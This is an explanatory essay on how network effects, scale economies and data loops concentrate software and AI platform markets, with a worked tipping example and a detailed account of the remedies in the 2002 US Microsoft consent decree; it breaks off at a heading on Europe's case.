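# Network effects and concentration among AI platform providers, and which software antitrust remedies transfer

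## How network effects concentrate software markets

A software platform is a program or online service on which other companies build their own products. Microsoft's Windows is a platform for desktop programs, and Google's Android is one for phone apps. Economists call these programs and apps complements because they add value to the platform. Very few companies often end up with most of a platform market. By the early 2000s, Windows had nearly the whole market for personal-computer operating systems. The usual explanation starts with a network effect, in which users and developers attract each other. People bought Windows because most software ran on it, and developers wrote for it because most people had it.

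AI companies now offer platforms too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell access to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses. Developers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of calls that lets one program use another. The same companies run assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) that outside businesses can connect their services to. The causes of concentration determine whether the cycle that favoured Windows also favours whichever AI provider gets ahead. They also determine whether the remedies that courts and regulators have tried on software companies, from forced disclosure of technical information to break-up, would work on AI providers, since a remedy for one cause can leave another in place.

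### Direct and indirect network effects

A telephone becomes more useful to its owner each time another household joins the network, which is a direct network effect. An indirect network effect works through complementary products. A personal computer becomes more useful as more people buy the same kind, because more software becomes available for it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished these two effects and argued that the extent of a network depends on which products are compatible. Any record played on any maker's stereo phonograph, so no single brand gained from its own size. Quadraphonic records played only on machines that shared their technology, so each technology had its own network. A court that orders compatibility therefore preserves the network effect but makes competitors share it.

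In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer with no other users and v(y) is the extra worth of a network that the buyer expects to reach size y. Buyers must choose before they can see how large each network will become, and the model's solutions are the outcomes in which their expectations come true. If all products are compatible, there is exactly one such outcome, with every firm selling the same amount. If they are incompatible, there can be several, even though the firms are identical. The firms may split the market evenly or unevenly, or one may have a monopoly. If v(A) is at least as large as A, where A is the highest r of any buyer, a firm can become a monopoly because buyers expect it to.

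Concentration increases over time when a market tips, meaning that a small lead grows by itself until one platform holds most of it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) explains that people who adopt one after another look at what earlier adopters did, so early choices count for more than late ones and the market becomes hard to move once it has settled. Klemperer credits a 1985 paper by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner with showing that, in theory, users can stay with an old standard when switching would be worthwhile (excess inertia) or rush to a new one when it would not (excess momentum).

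*Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, 2008) measures tipping as the difference between a market's expected concentration and the concentration expected without indirect network effects. Tipping does not require misconduct. According to Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*, which describes the same work, a product can win a very large share "simply because of indirect network effects".

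Platforms that serve two groups have the added problem that neither group will join without the other. Rochet and Tirole (2002) observed in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* that platform owners usually solve it by attracting one side with low prices and earning their money from the other. Game console makers sell the console at little or no profit and collect royalties from game developers. Sellers of PC operating systems did the reverse, helping developers and charging users.

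Rochet and Tirole also borrowed the internet term "multi-homing" to describe using several platforms at once. A shop that takes both Visa and American Express multi-homes, while a person who runs only Windows single-homes. Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* modelled the case in which one group wants to join every platform, which he called a competing bottleneck. Armstrong and Wright's *Two-sided Markets, Competitive Bottlenecks and Exclusive Contracts* found that in such markets platforms compete by subsidising buyers, and that the sellers, who join several platforms, get none of the gains from trade. So a software market can stay open to competing platforms even when the developers who support all of them benefit little.

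A platform owner has reasons to discourage multi-homing, and it can do so through exclusive contracts or by offering better development tools. Rochet and Tirole point out that better development kits and APIs draw developers towards a platform and, because developers' working hours are limited, away from its rivals. Competition authorities are unlikely to object to a good development kit, which is partly why these markets are hard to police.

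People often confuse switching costs with network effects, but switching costs come from a customer's own past choices rather than from other users. They are the money, time and lost work involved in moving from one supplier to another. Klemperer traces them to investments, such as learning a software package, that a customer has made with one seller and would have to repeat with the next. Without network effects, switching costs can even shrink a market leader. A large company that must charge old and new customers the same price is tempted to raise it to profit from its existing customers, and new customers then go to smaller rivals. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, note that switching costs block an entrant that needs many existing users quickly, while network effects block one that would start small and grow, so the combination leaves few ways to enter a market.

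Some economists think the profession has overstated the importance of network effects. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that theorists had modelled network externalities badly and applied the idea too widely, and that ownership and contracts resolve these externalities in many cases. They also dispute the most famous example, the claim that the QWERTY keyboard survived only because typists had already learned it. Klemperer regards their doubt about the general importance of network effects as a minority view, and he lists telecommunications, operating systems and credit cards among the industries where researchers have found significant ones. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection still has some force for platforms, because a platform's owner profits from a larger network and can build one by pricing low at the start, but the owner who does this best also ends up with the monopoly.

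### Scale economies and data feedback loops

Software markets also concentrate for reasons other than network effects, most obviously economies of scale. Writing a program is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer.

Katz and Shapiro called network effects "demand-side economies of scale" because size raises what customers will pay, whereas ordinary economies of scale lower the cost of serving them. Both can leave a market with only a few firms, but large fixed costs limit how many firms can survive and network effects do not. In Katz and Shapiro's model, an outcome with many equal firms is always possible alongside monopoly, and consumers' expectations determine which one occurs. Changing those expectations or making products compatible can therefore open the market, but neither would help much where fixed costs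 cause the concentration.

Farrell and Klemperer add that a network is harder to challenge than a factory. A rival with a cheaper product can win customers one at a time by quoting a lower price, but a rival with a better network must persuade each customer that the others will join too. In theory, the rival could offer a contract that sets a low price if the others stay away and a normal price if they join, but Farrell and Klemperer find that sellers rarely do this.

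The data feedback loop is a third mechanism. More users produce more data, which the company uses to improve its product, and the improved product attracts more users. Users care about the product's quality, which depends on past use, rather than how many other people use it. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model competing language-model companies whose data grows with their number of users, and describe this loop as a main route to tipping. The loop is an assumption of their model, and its strength in practice remains an empirical question.

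Each of these mechanisms needs a different remedy. Orders that make products work together address network effects, because a small platform can then offer the same contacts or apps as a large one. They don't help a company that cannot afford to train a model. An order to share data weakens a data loop, but would be pointless where the data make little difference to quality. The possible remedies for scale economies are cheaper inputs, such as publicly funded computing, or a right to license what the leader has already built.

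### A market of 100 users and 100 developers

A simple example shows how a modest advantage turns into a monopoly. Suppose two platforms, A and B, compete for 100 users, each of whom will pick one. There are 100 developers, each with one app. A developer earns $1 for every user of a platform it supports, but must pay to port its app there. Porting costs are spread evenly across developers from $0 to $100. If a platform has 60 users, supporting it is worthwhile for the 60 developers whose porting cost is below $60. In general, a platform has as many apps as users.

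Users gain 0.5 from each app on their platform. Their personal tastes range evenly from 60 in favour of B to 60 in favour of A. A is the better product by 10.

Each platform starts with 50 users and 50 apps. The apps cancel out, so with A's quality advantage of 10, everyone chooses A except those who prefer B by more than 10, and A ends the first round with 58 users. Developers follow the users, giving A about 58 apps to B's 42. That difference is worth 8 to every user and raises A's total advantage to 18. Some users with a slightly stronger preference for B now switch, and A reaches 65. The following rounds take it to 71, 76 and 80. Each round closes a sixth of the remaining distance to 100, and the process does not settle before then. At 100, A's apps (worth 50) and better quality (worth 10) fully offset even the strongest preference for B, which is 60.

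One formula covers this case and several others:

A's share (in per cent) = 50 + 50 × q / (T − N)

q is A's quality advantage, T is the strongest preference any user has for either platform, and N is what users would gain from having all the exclusive apps rather than none of them. With q = 10, T = 60 and N = 50, A's market share is 100 percent. The network effect effectively subtracts from the strength of users' preferences, so as N approaches T, even a tiny quality advantage gives A an overwhelming share of the market.

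If every app runs on both platforms, no app is exclusive, so N falls to zero and A gets 58%. If half the apps run on both and the other half behave as before, N is 25 and A gets 64%. If all the apps behave as before but tastes range more widely, from −100 to +100, A gets 60%.

| Change to the example | A's share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Half of the apps run on both platforms | 64% |
| Every app runs on both platforms | 58% |
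| Tastes range from −100 to +100 | 60% |

By the measure Dubé and colleagues proposed, tipping in the original market is 42 percentage points, the difference between A's 100% share and the 58% it would get on quality and taste alone.

The better product, A, wins in this version, where each app is worth 0.5. If each app is worth 0.8 instead, the outcome depends on where the market starts. A takes the whole market if it begins with more than 25 users, but B does if A begins with fewer, even though A is better. When everyone is on B, the person who likes A best would gain 70 by moving (60 from taste and 10 from quality) but lose 100 apps worth 80 in total, so nobody moves.

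The example also shows why the right remedy depends on the cause of concentration. Suppose every app again runs on both platforms, but A's quality rises by 0.5 for each user it has beyond B's total, because A learns from the extra data. The arithmetic is the same as in the original example, and A takes the whole market. An interoperability order would not help, because every app already runs on both platforms. Now suppose instead that there is no data loop, the split stays at 58 to 42, and each platform earns $1 per user and costs $50 to run. B loses $8 and closes. Sharing apps or data would not help B, which needs lower costs.

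The example ignores price. B could cut its price to keep its share, and A could raise its price to profit from its lead, which would give up some of that lead. Farrell and Klemperer report that theory is ambiguous about whether pricing strengthens or weakens the leader. In a model by Arthur and Rusczcynski, a large firm that wants profit quickly sets a high price and loses share, while a patient one sets a low price and reinforces its dominance.

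### What makes a market tip

In *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms*, Evans and Schmalensee name five factors that determine how concentrated a platform industry becomes. Indirect network effects and scale economies increase concentration, while congestion, differences between platforms and multi-homing reduce it. The other economists cited above add a few more factors in their work on compatibility and expectations.

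| | Favours one platform | Keeps several alive |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | Users value every further app | Users need a few apps and care little about the rest |
| Tastes | Users want much the same thing | Users differ, and platforms specialise |
| Developers | A second platform is costly to support, or a contract forbids it | Developers support several platforms cheaply |
| Users | Each person uses one platform | People use several side by side |
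| Compatibility | The leader keeps its interfaces closed | Shared standards or adapters connect rival products |
| Expectations | Everyone expects the same company to win | There is no obvious favourite |
| Size | Fixed costs are high | Large platforms become crowded or slow to improve |

Near-monopoly is uncommon among two-sided platforms. According to figures Evans and Schmalensee collected, Visa had 45% of American card spending in 2004, and most people with an American Express card also carried a Visa or MasterCard. Sony shipped 63% of the games consoles in North America in 2003, when households with a console owned 1.4 on average. Operating systems were the exception, with Microsoft taking 96% of revenue in 2004 and most people using just one system.

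The applications barrier to entry is the difficulty of entering an operating-system market when most software runs only on the incumbent's system. The American case against Microsoft centred on this barrier. Developers of PC software commonly wrote for more than one system, which ought to have kept the market open, but the number who did so is a poor guide to whether the smaller system had the programs people wanted.

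Compatibility is usually a company's choice, though the table treats it as given. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit everyone taken together, while small companies tend to favour it, sometimes when it is not worth the cost. Much depends on whether one company can make products compatible on its own. A common standard needs everyone's agreement, so the largest firm can veto it, but a single firm can build an adapter, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. The incumbent's natural response is to block the adapter. Farrell and Klemperer mention intellectual property, secrecy and frequent interface changes as ways of doing so, and most interoperability disputes are about one of these. However, a monopolist can sometimes gain from letting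 a competitor in, because buyers who fear high prices later will expect a small network and pay less now.

AI is lowering porting costs. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that AI generates 46% of new code on that site. But lower porting costs may not stop platforms from tipping. In the worked example, A still wins the whole market when every porting cost is halved. A now has all 100 apps once it has 50 users, but B loses two apps for each user who leaves, so the gap between the two libraries does not change. Tipping stops abruptly when the most expensive port costs less than about $42. Every developer then finds it worthwhile to serve the 42 users who would choose B on taste and quality, so B keeps a full set of apps and A's share drops to 58%.

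Catovic concludes that cheaper production brings in more app builders, but people have no more attention to give them, so the average app gets less and a few popular ones take most of it. He reports that 1% of the publishers earning money on Apple's American app store collect about 94% of the revenue. Cheaper production may therefore keep platforms in competition and still leave the app market concentrated.

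### The layers of the AI industry

"The AI market" is really several markets stacked on each other, and the mechanisms differ from one to the next.

Chips and cloud computing form the bottom layer, where scale matters most. Companies such as Nvidia design the processors, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent access to them in large data centres. According to *Neural Network Effects*, a 2024 essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the computing power laboratories put into leading models had grown about fourfold every year for 15 years.

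The next layer is foundation models, which developers reach through APIs. Training is a large fixed cost, while running a trained model costs relatively little per use, and one model can serve many industries. INET judged network effects weaker for AI models than for social media, and saw more danger in data feedback loops and in users staying with the system they know. It also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the company with the best AI uses it to build the next one faster. None of this had produced a monopoly by October 2024, when INET counted at least 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. Usage data can show directly whether developers become tied to a leading model.

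The resemblance to Windows is closest in the layer above the models, which consists of assistants and apps. An assistant that lets other companies connect their services has to attract both users and service providers, and each group makes it more useful to the other. An ordinary app built on a model has no such network effect unless its users have a reason to want other users there. Assistants also gather data from their users, who could lose their conversation history by switching.

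The top layer consists of the devices and older software through which people reach an assistant: phones, operating systems, browsers and messaging services. Several of these markets tipped years ago. A messaging service is a clear example of a direct network effect, and its owner can decide which assistants to allow in it.

Some companies work in more than one layer. INET pointed to Google's merger of its AI efforts, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's ties to Anthropic. It was concerned that a company can withhold an input it controls, such as cloud computing, from rival model developers, or use its power in one market to win another. A model maker might then face little competition even though nothing about models themselves made their market tip.

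### The remedies

Antitrust authorities have a fairly small set of tools for all this, and the names recur in almost every case.

- An interoperability mandate obliges a company to let rivals' products work with its own.
- Compulsory licensing obliges it to license patents, code or technical information to others.
- Unbundling obliges it to sell or supply separately products that it had supplied together.
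- A choice screen asks users to pick a product, such as a browser, from a list that includes rivals.
- A ban on exclusive dealing stops a company from paying or requiring partners to shut out competitors.
- A data-sharing order gives rivals some of the data that the leader collected from its users.
- An access order requires a platform to admit rival services, often on the terms it gives its own.
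- Structural separation splits a company or bars it from a line of business.

Interoperability and access orders lower N in the worked example, since they reduce what a user gives up by choosing the smaller platform. A ban on exclusive dealing can do the same if contracts, rather than porting costs, were keeping developers on one side. Unbundling and choice screens act on users, and the example gives reason for caution about them. In the original market, if a choice screen moved 20 users from A to B, the shift would reverse within a few rounds because the apps would still favour A. In the version with apps worth 0.8, moving enough users at once could change the winner permanently, so the timing and size of a remedy matter a great deal in a market with a critical mass.

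Structural separation changes a company's incentives. An operating-system company that sells no applications has less reason to hamper other companies' applications, but its operating system keeps all its network effects.

Klemperer recommends a cautious presumption in favour of compatibility, with particular suspicion where a company chose incompatibility as a strategy. The presumption is cautious because compatibility has drawbacks. Adapters can be expensive, a shared standard can delay design changes until a committee agrees, and a company may invest less in an interface that it cannot keep to itself. Katz and Shapiro also show that when only some firms in a market make their products compatible, total output can fall, and the firms that did so can even go out of business.

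## The applications barrier around Windows and the 2002 US decree

In May 1998 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The case led to a court judgment, usually called the consent decree, that took effect in November 2002 and ended in May 2011. It banned exclusive dealing and ordered Microsoft to disclose and license technical information. A committee of software experts checked whether Microsoft complied and left an unusually detailed record, but people still disagree about whether the decree did any good.

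### How the barrier protected Windows

The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible processors. Even with Apple's Mac included, Microsoft had over 80%. A large share does not prove a monopoly, because new rivals may be about to enter, so the government also had to show what kept rivals out.

The applications barrier to entry arose partly from the cost of porting programs between operating systems. Programs rely on the operating system for routine jobs. For example, a developer who wants a program to draw a box on the screen can call a Windows API instead of writing the code. Each operating system has different APIs, so porting the program to another one means rewriting those parts. Developers often charged more for the ported version to recover the cost.

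IBM's operating system OS/2 had about 2,500 applications at its peak, while Judge Jackson counted more than 70,000 for Windows. Microsoft objected that people use only a tiny fraction of these, so a rival should not need nearly that many. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), explaining that buyers also think about programs they might want later. They want a choice within each category, in case one program disappoints them, and assurance that new versions will keep coming. OS/2 gave them less assurance on all of these points.

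The figure of 70,000 is open to question. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, checked it against Amazon's catalogue and found only 8,301 "productivity" titles. Removing duplicates and programs for other systems left at most 1,300 distinct Windows desktop applications, plus some 3,500 games and educational programs. But Amazon's catalogue leaves out software that companies wrote for themselves or sold directly. The barrier also depends on how many more applications Windows had than its rivals, and an equally strict count would presumably shrink the rivals' totals too.

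A newcomer could not simply pay developers to write the missing applications, because the cost would have far exceeded the likely return. Each developer preferred to wait until others had committed. Judge Jackson found that developers did have one incentive to go early, because the first word processor on a new system has no competition for that system's users. But this incentive disappears once every major category has one program, and the system can then stop gaining applications while it still offers too little choice to attract most buyers. A small company called Be had some success with an operating system for people who worked with multimedia, but such a niche product was no threat to Windows.

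Microsoft also argued that the barrier merely reflected Windows' popularity. The appeals court accepted that Windows might have won its lead fairly, but said the barrier would protect any dominant system whatever its quality, so Microsoft could hold off even a better product.

### Browsers and Java as middleware

Middleware is software that runs on top of an operating system and offers its own APIs to other programs. The two examples in the case were Netscape's web browser, Navigator, and Java, a set of programming technologies from Sun Microsystems. Both ran on several operating systems. A program that relied entirely on Navigator's APIs would run wherever Navigator did, with little or no porting. If every app were written this way, all apps in the worked example above would run on both platforms, N would fall to zero, and the market would no longer tip.

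Middleware also had an easier way into the market than a new operating system. Switching to OS/2 meant giving up Windows programs, but installing a browser on Windows did not. The Justice Department argued that a developer could reach more customers by writing for a widely used browser than for a new operating system that started with very few users. Netscape could therefore build a user base for developers on Windows itself.

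Judge Jackson found that no middleware yet had enough APIs to support a full-featured office program, and that developing them would take several years. Microsoft argued that the government contradicted itself by leaving middleware out of the market definition while accusing Microsoft of suppressing it as a competitor. The appeals court disagreed, because the law also protects rivals that are not yet strong enough to take customers.

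Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, summarise how Microsoft responded to the threat. In 1995 it offered to divide the browser market with Netscape. When Netscape refused, Microsoft withheld technical information and tried to keep Navigator from reaching users in the easiest ways. Its contracts limited PC makers' freedom to remove access to its own browser, Internet Explorer, or to promote rival products when a new PC first started. It made deals with internet access providers and software developers that favoured Internet Explorer, and built the browser into Windows.

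To counter Java, Microsoft produced a faster version that worked only with Windows, and its development tools misled programmers into writing Windows-only programs. It also threatened to favour Intel's competitor AMD if Intel helped Sun with Java. These tactics could work without making Navigator or Java worse, as long as they kept both from gaining enough users and developers to become platforms.

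### What the appeals court decided

In April 2000 Judge Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by illegally maintaining its Windows monopoly, attempting to monopolise the browser market and tying Internet Explorer to Windows. In June he ordered the company to split into an operating-system business and an applications business. On 28 June 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld only part of his ruling on appeal.

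The appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. This offence requires monopoly power that the company got or kept by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. The court condemned the restrictions on PC makers, the exclusive contracts, the binding of Internet Explorer to Windows and the deception of Java developers. But it allowed Microsoft to make its own incompatible version of Java, holding that a monopolist does not break the law "simply by developing a product that is incompatible with those of its rivals". This limited the remedy that followed, because Microsoft had no general duty to make Windows work with competing products.

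The appeals court reversed the ruling on the browser market. Judge Jackson had decided the tying claim under a rule that treats some kinds of tying as illegal without inquiry into their benefits. The appeals court held that this rule was wrong for the case and sent the claim back for reconsideration. The remedy therefore had to rest on monopoly maintenance.

Causation was the weakest part of the government's case. Judge Jackson had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would have brought real competition to operating systems if Microsoft had left them alone. The appeals court found Microsoft liable without that proof because the company had harmed young rivals through conduct that did nothing for competition. But the court said the missing proof mattered for the remedy, especially a break-up, which requires stronger evidence that the illegal conduct kept the company dominant.

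The court had more immediate reasons for vacating the break-up order. It had set aside some of the rulings behind the order. Judge Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy and had not explained how his order would restore competition. He had also given secret interviews to journalists and insulted Microsoft's executives in public. The court found no actual bias, but it sent the case to a different judge.

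The break-up would have left the whole Windows monopoly with one of the two new companies. The government expected separation to give the applications company an incentive to seek customers on every operating system. The appeals court never tested this argument, though it suggested that a break-up suits a company formed by mergers better than a "unitary company" like Microsoft.

The D.C. Circuit warned that any remedy would come late. More than six years had passed since the first conduct in the complaint, which the court said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". An order against particular practices might come after innovation had made them obsolete, and a structural order would have to restore competition in a market that had changed dramatically.

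### The 2002 judgment, provision by provision

The new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, told the parties in September 2001 to negotiate around the clock. The Justice Department and nine states settled with Microsoft that November. Other states sought stricter terms. Kollar-Kotelly, who compared designing the remedy to "trying to shoe a galloping horse", gave them almost the same terms after a separate hearing.

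The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment*, dated 12 November 2002, had an original term of five years. Its provisions, as set out in the Justice Department's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, applied to Internet Explorer and Microsoft's Java software, and also to three products the trial had not covered: Windows Media Player, Windows Messenger and the email program Outlook Express.

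Microsoft had to disclose the APIs that these products used to obtain services from Windows, so a rival media player could use the same Windows features as Windows Media Player. By July 2003 Microsoft had published about 290 more APIs. Page and Childers report that this requirement caused few enforcement problems because Microsoft already documented thousands of APIs to attract developers to Windows.

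PC makers gained the right to put rival middleware on the desktop and in the Start menu. They could make it start automatically wherever Microsoft's equivalent would otherwise have done so, and they could offer buyers a second operating system. Users and PC makers could also remove access to Microsoft's middleware and choose a rival product as the default. But Microsoft could hide Internet Explorer and leave its code in Windows. The right to replace a default covered only rival products with at least a million copies distributed in the United States in the previous year, so it excluded products just starting out. Windows could also ask the user to approve changes to the PC maker's arrangement of icons 14 days after a new PC first started.

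PC makers would not use these rights if Microsoft could punish them for it, so the judgment banned retaliation against those that sold or promoted competing software or shipped computers with two operating systems. Microsoft had to license Windows to the 20 largest PC makers on uniform terms and publish the royalties on a website they could all see, so it could not easily hide a punishment in the price. Before ending one of their licences, it had to give written reasons and at least 30 days to fix the problem. Microsoft could still offer volume discounts and reward PC makers in proportion to how much they promoted its products.

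The decree gave software and hardware developers similar protection. Microsoft could not pay developers to stay away from competing platforms or pay companies to promote its software exclusively, with exceptions such as genuine joint ventures.

A three-person technical committee monitored Microsoft's compliance with the decree. Microsoft chose one member, the government and the states chose another, and those two picked the third. The committee had an office on Microsoft's campus and access to the Windows source code. It could interview employees and hire its own staff, and Microsoft paid its costs. It could not issue orders or speak publicly, and nobody could use its findings as evidence in court, so the government and the states had to gather their own evidence and ask the judge to enforce the judgment.

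The judgment covered only personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. Its definitions expressly excluded servers, handheld computers and telephones.

### Why the judgment covered communications protocols

The remaining provision, which took up most of the next nine years, required Microsoft to license to others, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, any communications protocol built into Windows that a PC used to communicate with Microsoft's own server software. A communications protocol is a set of rules for the order and format of the messages computers exchange. When an office worker prints to a shared printer or saves a file on the company network, the PC (the client) and a central computer (the server) use a protocol to communicate.

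Servers had played almost no part in the trial. According to Page and Childers, the demand about servers came up in settlement talks in early 2000, after the evidence had closed. By then Microsoft had dropped its exclusive contracts, and Justice Department officials were more worried that it would next make Windows work badly with other companies' servers, so that businesses would have to buy Microsoft's. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, signed a draft that included a version of the demand, but the government and the states asked for more and the talks collapsed.

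The 2001 settlement included a provision based on the same idea. Judge Kollar-Kotelly admitted that the provision went beyond what the courts had found illegal, but she defended it as consistent with the theory of the case. Programs were moving from PCs to servers. A server that ran enough programs could become a platform, as Navigator might have done, and its users would no longer care whether their PCs ran Windows. This could happen only if other companies' servers worked with Windows PCs as well as Microsoft's servers did. She later called the provision "the cornerstone" of the judgment.

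### What Microsoft had to document

Microsoft first counted about 100 protocols and later found around 30 more. It had never formally documented them, even for its own staff. Ten technical writers produced the first 5,000 pages of documentation by August 2002, and for the next year the government's complaints were mostly about price and licence terms.

Few companies wanted to license the protocols. Microsoft had four licensees in July 2003, and Judge Kollar-Kotelly said she was "very, very concerned". Microsoft cut its royalties, advertised in *The Wall Street Journal* and approached more than 100 companies again. By April 2004 it had 14 licensees. When the Justice Department asked companies why they had refused, some blamed the royalties or the legal restrictions, some said they lacked the expertise, and others said they did not need the protocols.

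In 2004 the focus shifted from selling licences to improving the documentation. The government held that a licensee must be able to use everything a protocol could do. The technical committee tested this by having its engineers write a small working program for each protocol, using only Microsoft's documentation. Whenever they got stuck, they filed a report and Microsoft had to fix the problem. By February 2006 they had filed more than 1,000 reports and Microsoft had resolved about 300.

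Microsoft also agreed to build parsers, tools that turn network traffic into a form engineers can read. The work was supposed to take a year, but the project grew to include automatic checking of live traffic against the documentation, and Microsoft later abandoned most of the additions. Meanwhile, it gave licensees access to the Windows source code and 500 hours of free technical support. Page and Childers put the value of the support alone at $62,500 or more, which exceeds the original $50,000 deposit for a licence.

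In May 2006 Microsoft stopped fixing the problems in its documentation one by one. Robert Muglia, a senior vice president, took charge and decided to rewrite much of it. The Justice Department asked the court for more time so that protocol licensing would get "a full opportunity to succeed". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modified Final Judgment* (2006) extended the protocol provisions to November 2009 and required Microsoft to keep Muglia on the project.

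In January 2008, at the request of some states and over the Justice Department's opposition, Judge Kollar-Kotelly extended almost all the other provisions to November 2009 as well. She ruled that five years of delay had kept the judgment from having its intended effect, and she blamed Microsoft alone, though she did not find that it had deliberately broken the rules. Licensees still lacked documentation that was "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable", and more than 900 problems remained open in the rewritten version.

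The parties agreed to a further extension in April 2009, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then issued its *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009). According to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires* (2011), the decree formally ended on 12 May 2011. A provision that was meant to take nine months to set up and run for five years had lasted until eight and a half years after the 2002 judgment.

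### What the licensees built

By June 2007, 29 companies had taken licences that normally carried royalties, and another 12 had royalty-free licences for published protocols. Thirteen licensees had shipped products. Most licences covered a narrow task, such as streaming media or filtering network traffic through a firewall.

Only six companies had taken the general licence, the one most likely to lead to a competing platform. Three of them were shipping products, two had never opened the documentation and one had gone out of business. By early 2008 there were 47 licensees, 16 of them making products, but none of the six general licensees had built a general server product. From July 2003 to early 2008, Microsoft's staff on the project grew from 10 to 630.

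Licensees made little use of the help Microsoft offered. In December 2006 Microsoft held an event where licensees could test their products with its engineers, and two licensees attended. It also opened a free testing laboratory, which one company had used by June 2007.

Page and Childers, a law professor and a former software developer at the University of Florida, think most companies did not need the protocols. A company could connect its servers to Windows PCs by using standard internet protocols or by installing its own software on the PC. Novell, which competed with Microsoft in servers, installed its own software, which used ordinary Windows APIs and gave users more features than Microsoft's equivalent. A company that hoped to replace Windows would also be reluctant to depend on a licence from Microsoft.

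Judge Kollar-Kotelly thought more companies would take licences once the documentation was finished. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, reply that the documentation had already improved greatly and the price had fallen to zero, yet fewer than ten companies a year had taken licences. They add that licensees had reported only 12 of the unresolved problems Microsoft listed in June 2008. Almost all the rest came from testing by the committee or Microsoft, so the committee was holding Microsoft to a standard that no customer had asked for.

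However, at least one important competitor did want the protocol information. Samba, a project whose free software lets other companies' servers stand in for Microsoft's, had worked out some of the protocols itself by analysing network traffic. The American judgment let Microsoft charge royalties and forbid licensees to pass their rights on, terms that suit a company selling its own products far better than a project that gives its code away. Samba eventually obtained a licence through the separate European case. Microsoft put the documentation on its website for free in 2008, and by June people had downloaded parts of it more than 146,000 times. Downloads are weak evidence of use, but they suggest that the number of licences understated the interest.

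### Did the decree work?

One argument that the decree failed is that Microsoft still took nearly all operating-system revenue in 2004, two years into the decree, and no licensee ever built a rival platform. The decree stopped Microsoft from attacking middleware, but existing programs still ran only on Windows, so the applications barrier was unchanged.

Judge Kollar-Kotelly rejected market share as the test of the judgment's success, writing in 2008 that the judgment was meant to stop illegal conduct and not necessarily to reduce a monopoly that Microsoft had acquired lawfully. By her standard, it could succeed even if Windows kept its whole share, as long as a future competitor like Netscape got a fair chance.

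Defenders of the decree argue that without it, Microsoft could have used its contracts with PC makers against Google as it had against Netscape. Google reached most of its early users through browsers on Windows PCs, and Microsoft made both the operating system and the leading browser.

The web did weaken the barrier, much as the government had predicted. By 2008, as Page and Childers describe, many popular kinds of program had versions that ran on web servers, and anyone with a modern browser could use them on any operating system. The browser had become the platform that Netscape had hoped to build. But these services used standard internet protocols, not the ones Microsoft was working so hard to document, so the protocol programme did little to bring them about.

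The effect of the rules on contracts and retaliation is harder to judge. Microsoft had dropped its exclusive contracts by early 2000, more than two years before the judgment took effect. It also paid billions of dollars to settle private lawsuits, which would have discouraged a repeat with or without the judgment. The growth of smartphones is even weaker evidence that the judgment worked, since it did not cover phones and could have helped there only by making Microsoft more cautious in general.

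Several kinds of evidence could settle more of this:

- **PC makers' choices.** If the judgment gave them real freedom, the share of new PCs with a rival browser or media player should have risen after November 2002, and most clearly among companies that Microsoft had previously threatened.
- **Products outside the judgment.** Microsoft's conduct towards rivals in browsers and media players could be compared with its conduct in handheld devices and servers. In 1999 Gates had suggested making Office work better with Microsoft's handheld devices than with Nokia's. If Microsoft did such things only where the judgment did not apply, the judgment was probably restraining it.
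- **Internal documents.** Emails showing that managers dropped a plan against Google or another rival because of the judgment would be the most direct evidence. If they dropped it for fear of private lawsuits, the credit belongs elsewhere.
- **Complaints.** The technical committee recorded complaints from other companies and what Microsoft did about them, but the judgment made its reports confidential.
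- **The end of the decree.** A change in Microsoft's contracts soon after May 2011 would suggest that the rules had mattered. No change would prove little, because by then the web was well established.

On the evidence so far, protocol licensing failed to create a rival to Windows, but the rules on contracts may have helped protect rivals that emerged without the licenses.

### Conditions for the remedy to work

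Compulsory licensing could work only if companies wanted the licensed information. The government surveyed companies about the protocols only after the judgment was in force, and many said they had no use for them. If it had asked earlier, it could have dropped the provision or rewritten it around what competitors such as Samba were already trying to do. License terms such as royalties and limits on passing on rights can also exclude the competitor that would make most use of the information.

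The parties also needed to agree on when the documentation was finished. Microsoft seems to have thought in 2002 that it had largely complied by handing over 5,000 pages of it. The government wanted something closer to a tutorial, and the standard changed three times in three years. Page and Childers propose judging documentation as a commercial software company would, by whether real developers can build their products with it and get their questions answered. The API provision caused far less trouble because Microsoft already had a working system for publishing APIs, and its own engineers and outside developers used them every day.

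Speed mattered most because, by the time the government proposed its remedy in April 2000, it already accepted that Navigator and Java no longer had any prospect of lowering the applications barrier. The rules that took effect in 2002 could protect only a later challenger, and only if they were still in force when one appeared.

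## Europe's orders against Microsoft on interoperability and bundling

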